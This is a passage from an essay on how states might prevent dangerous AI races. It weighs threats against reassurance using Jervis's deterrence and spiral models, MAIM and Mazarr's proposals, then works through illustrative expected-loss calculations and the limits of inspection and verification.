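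Reassuring a rival is easier when it doubts that AI will bring a decisive advantage or that the other side would get it first. Suppose China sees a 50 percent chance that AI can bring a decisive advantage, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40 percent chance that the United States would then use it to threaten China's survival. The combined chance is 10 percent. If China would attack only above 8 percent, lowering the last estimate from 40 to 30 percent would be enough to prevent an attack, because the combined chance would fall to 7.5 percent. If China were certain about the first two points, the last estimate would have to fall to 8 percent or lower.

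Mazarr suggests a broader strategy of mutual reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and could cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also gather better intelligence, keep investing so it does not fall far behind, and make its society and infrastructure more resilient.

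Part of this strategy conflicts with MAIM. Mazarr wants to hide, disperse and defend AI facilities so that nobody can destroy them in a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja want rival projects to stay visible and vulnerable, and warn that heavy protection could look like a drastic escalation. Inspectors would also find hidden facilities harder to check, so hiding them from attack could make a state's promises less believable.

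### Threatening a frightened state

Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, contrasts two ways that misreading another state can lead to war. In the deterrence model, an aggressive state underestimates how willing others are to fight, perhaps because it takes their concessions for weakness. In the spiral model, two states that could have settled their differences each exaggerate the other's hostility, and each one's threats confirm the other's fears. Firmness is the remedy in the first case and conciliation in the second, and using either in the wrong case can make things worse.

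Jervis stresses that people who argue over the two models are usually disagreeing about a particular state's intentions. The same is true of arguments about AI. If China wants to dominate, a credible threat to its data centres might restrain it. If it is racing because it fears American domination, the threat would give it more reason to race and to hide its work. American officials might then take the secrecy as confirmation that China wants to dominate.

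Governments often overlook this danger. Richard Perle, later an American assistant secretary of defence, argued that the United States should build up its arms if it was unsure of Soviet intentions. He reasoned that the weapons would be needed if the Soviet Union was aggressive and would only waste money if it was not. This ignores the possibility that the weapons would frighten a peaceful Soviet Union into arming further. Jervis thinks states overestimate others' hostility more often than they underestimate it. As American troops advanced through North Korea in 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson assumed that China knew it was in no danger. When China intervened, American leaders concluded that it must be relentlessly hostile.

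But tension can also rise without a spiral, when two states' goals conflict. The United States and Japan grew steadily more hostile in the 1930s for this reason. Japan would risk defeat rather than give up dominating China, and the United States would fight rather than let Japan succeed, so reassurance would not have removed the conflict.

According to the MIT notes, the risk of making concessions depends on a state's strength and self-image as well as its motives. Conceding to a strong state is riskier because it is more likely to believe that its threats worked. Concessions may be safer with an aggressive state that does not see itself as aggressive. Glaser (1992) argues in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* that analysts recommend the wrong policies, and make their own country less secure, when they ignore how a military policy affects an adversary's goals and its view of the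 defender's resolve.

### Choosing a remedy without knowing the cause

The table compares how the main remedies would likely affect a state that is building a dangerous system, depending on which of the four views is right.

| Remedy | Good-faith error | Conflicting interests | Distrust | Motivated belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the danger | Stops the state if the evidence is strong enough | Stops it only if the risk is above its break-even point | Lowers the trust it needs, but does not reveal its rival's plans | The state may explain it away |
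| Reassurance about rivals | Has little effect on its view of the technology | May help it pull ahead | Stops it if the reassurance is credible | Works only if fear of rivals feeds the belief |
| Compensation | Works, but may cost more than evidence would | Works if the payment is large enough and tied to restraint | Helps mainly if it makes losing the race less harmful | Expensive, because the state expects the project to succeed |
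| Threats | May stop it, but also lead it to hide useful evidence | Work if they are credible and costly enough | Confirm its fears | The state may dismiss them as bluff |

*Deterrence and Perception* adds that threats can fail even against the right target, because the two sides may disagree about how harmful or how likely the punishment would be.

Suppose Ruritania must choose between threats and reassurance but does not know whether Arcadia is ambitious or afraid. The invented percentages below give the chance that Arcadia builds anyway.

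| Ruritania's policy | Arcadia is ambitious | Arcadia is afraid | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| Reassurance | 90% | 20% | 55% |

Ruritania still expects to lose 1.08 if Arcadia builds. If there is an even chance that Arcadia is afraid, Ruritania loses 0.65 on average by making threats and 0.59 by offering reassurance. Threats become the better choice if Ruritania thinks the chance that Arcadia is afraid is below 46 percent.

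The calculation leaves out the harm that threats could do. If they also brought a 5 percent chance of a war in which Ruritania would lose 5, the expected loss from making threats would rise by 0.25. Ruritania should then prefer reassurance unless it put the chance that Arcadia was afraid below 28 percent. If states tend to overestimate hostility, as Jervis believes, Ruritania should also raise its first estimate of that chance before comparing it with either figure.

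Jervis recommends policies that will not fail disastrously if their assumptions are wrong. Such policies combine firmness with reassurance, though he admits that neither governments nor scholars have fully worked out how to do this. For AI, a state might promise never to attack a rival's ordinary commercial systems, offer to accept the same limits it demands, and threaten a response only if the rival breaks an agreed and observable limit. A frightened rival could then avoid the threat without leaving itself exposed.

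### What verification can and cannot do

Verification is useful on all four views. Inspectors can bring new evidence to a state that has misjudged the danger, and their conclusions may be harder to dismiss than a rival's warning. They can also confirm that a state paid under a bargain is keeping its side, or show a frightened state that its rival has stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, outside evaluators who work inside a laboratory and report on AI models before release would shorten the delay that makes secret racing attractive.

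An offer of inspection can also help with the diagnosis. Leaving aside the risk of war, Ruritania might first propose mutual inspections, then reassure Arcadia if it accepts and threaten it if it refuses. If a frightened Arcadia would accept 60 percent of the time and an ambitious one 20 percent, the average chance that Arcadia builds is 45 percent, down from 55 percent under reassurance alone. But an ambitious Arcadia may learn to accept for the sake of appearances. If it accepts as often as a frightened one, the chance rises to 57 percent, and Ruritania would do better to ignore the answer.

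Deception is a problem for every kind of inspection. Jervis cites the historian Robert Seton-Watson's view that even the most anti-Russian members of Benjamin Disraeli's cabinet would have been reassured by reading the czar's private telegrams to his ambassador in London. But if the czar had known they were reading his telegrams, he could have written them to mislead. Similarly, a government can open one laboratory to inspectors and move its most sensitive work to another.

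Accurate inspection carries risks of its own. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, two states that learn they are nearly level may take greater risks to get ahead. An attacker could also use inspectors' reports to choose which data centres to hit, so a state that fears sabotage has a good reason to keep inspectors out.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states will not hurry to accept verification without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage could provide one. That may be true of an ambitious state with much to hide. A frightened state might accept inspection without any threat, and threatening it first could convince it that the inspectors were there to choose targets.
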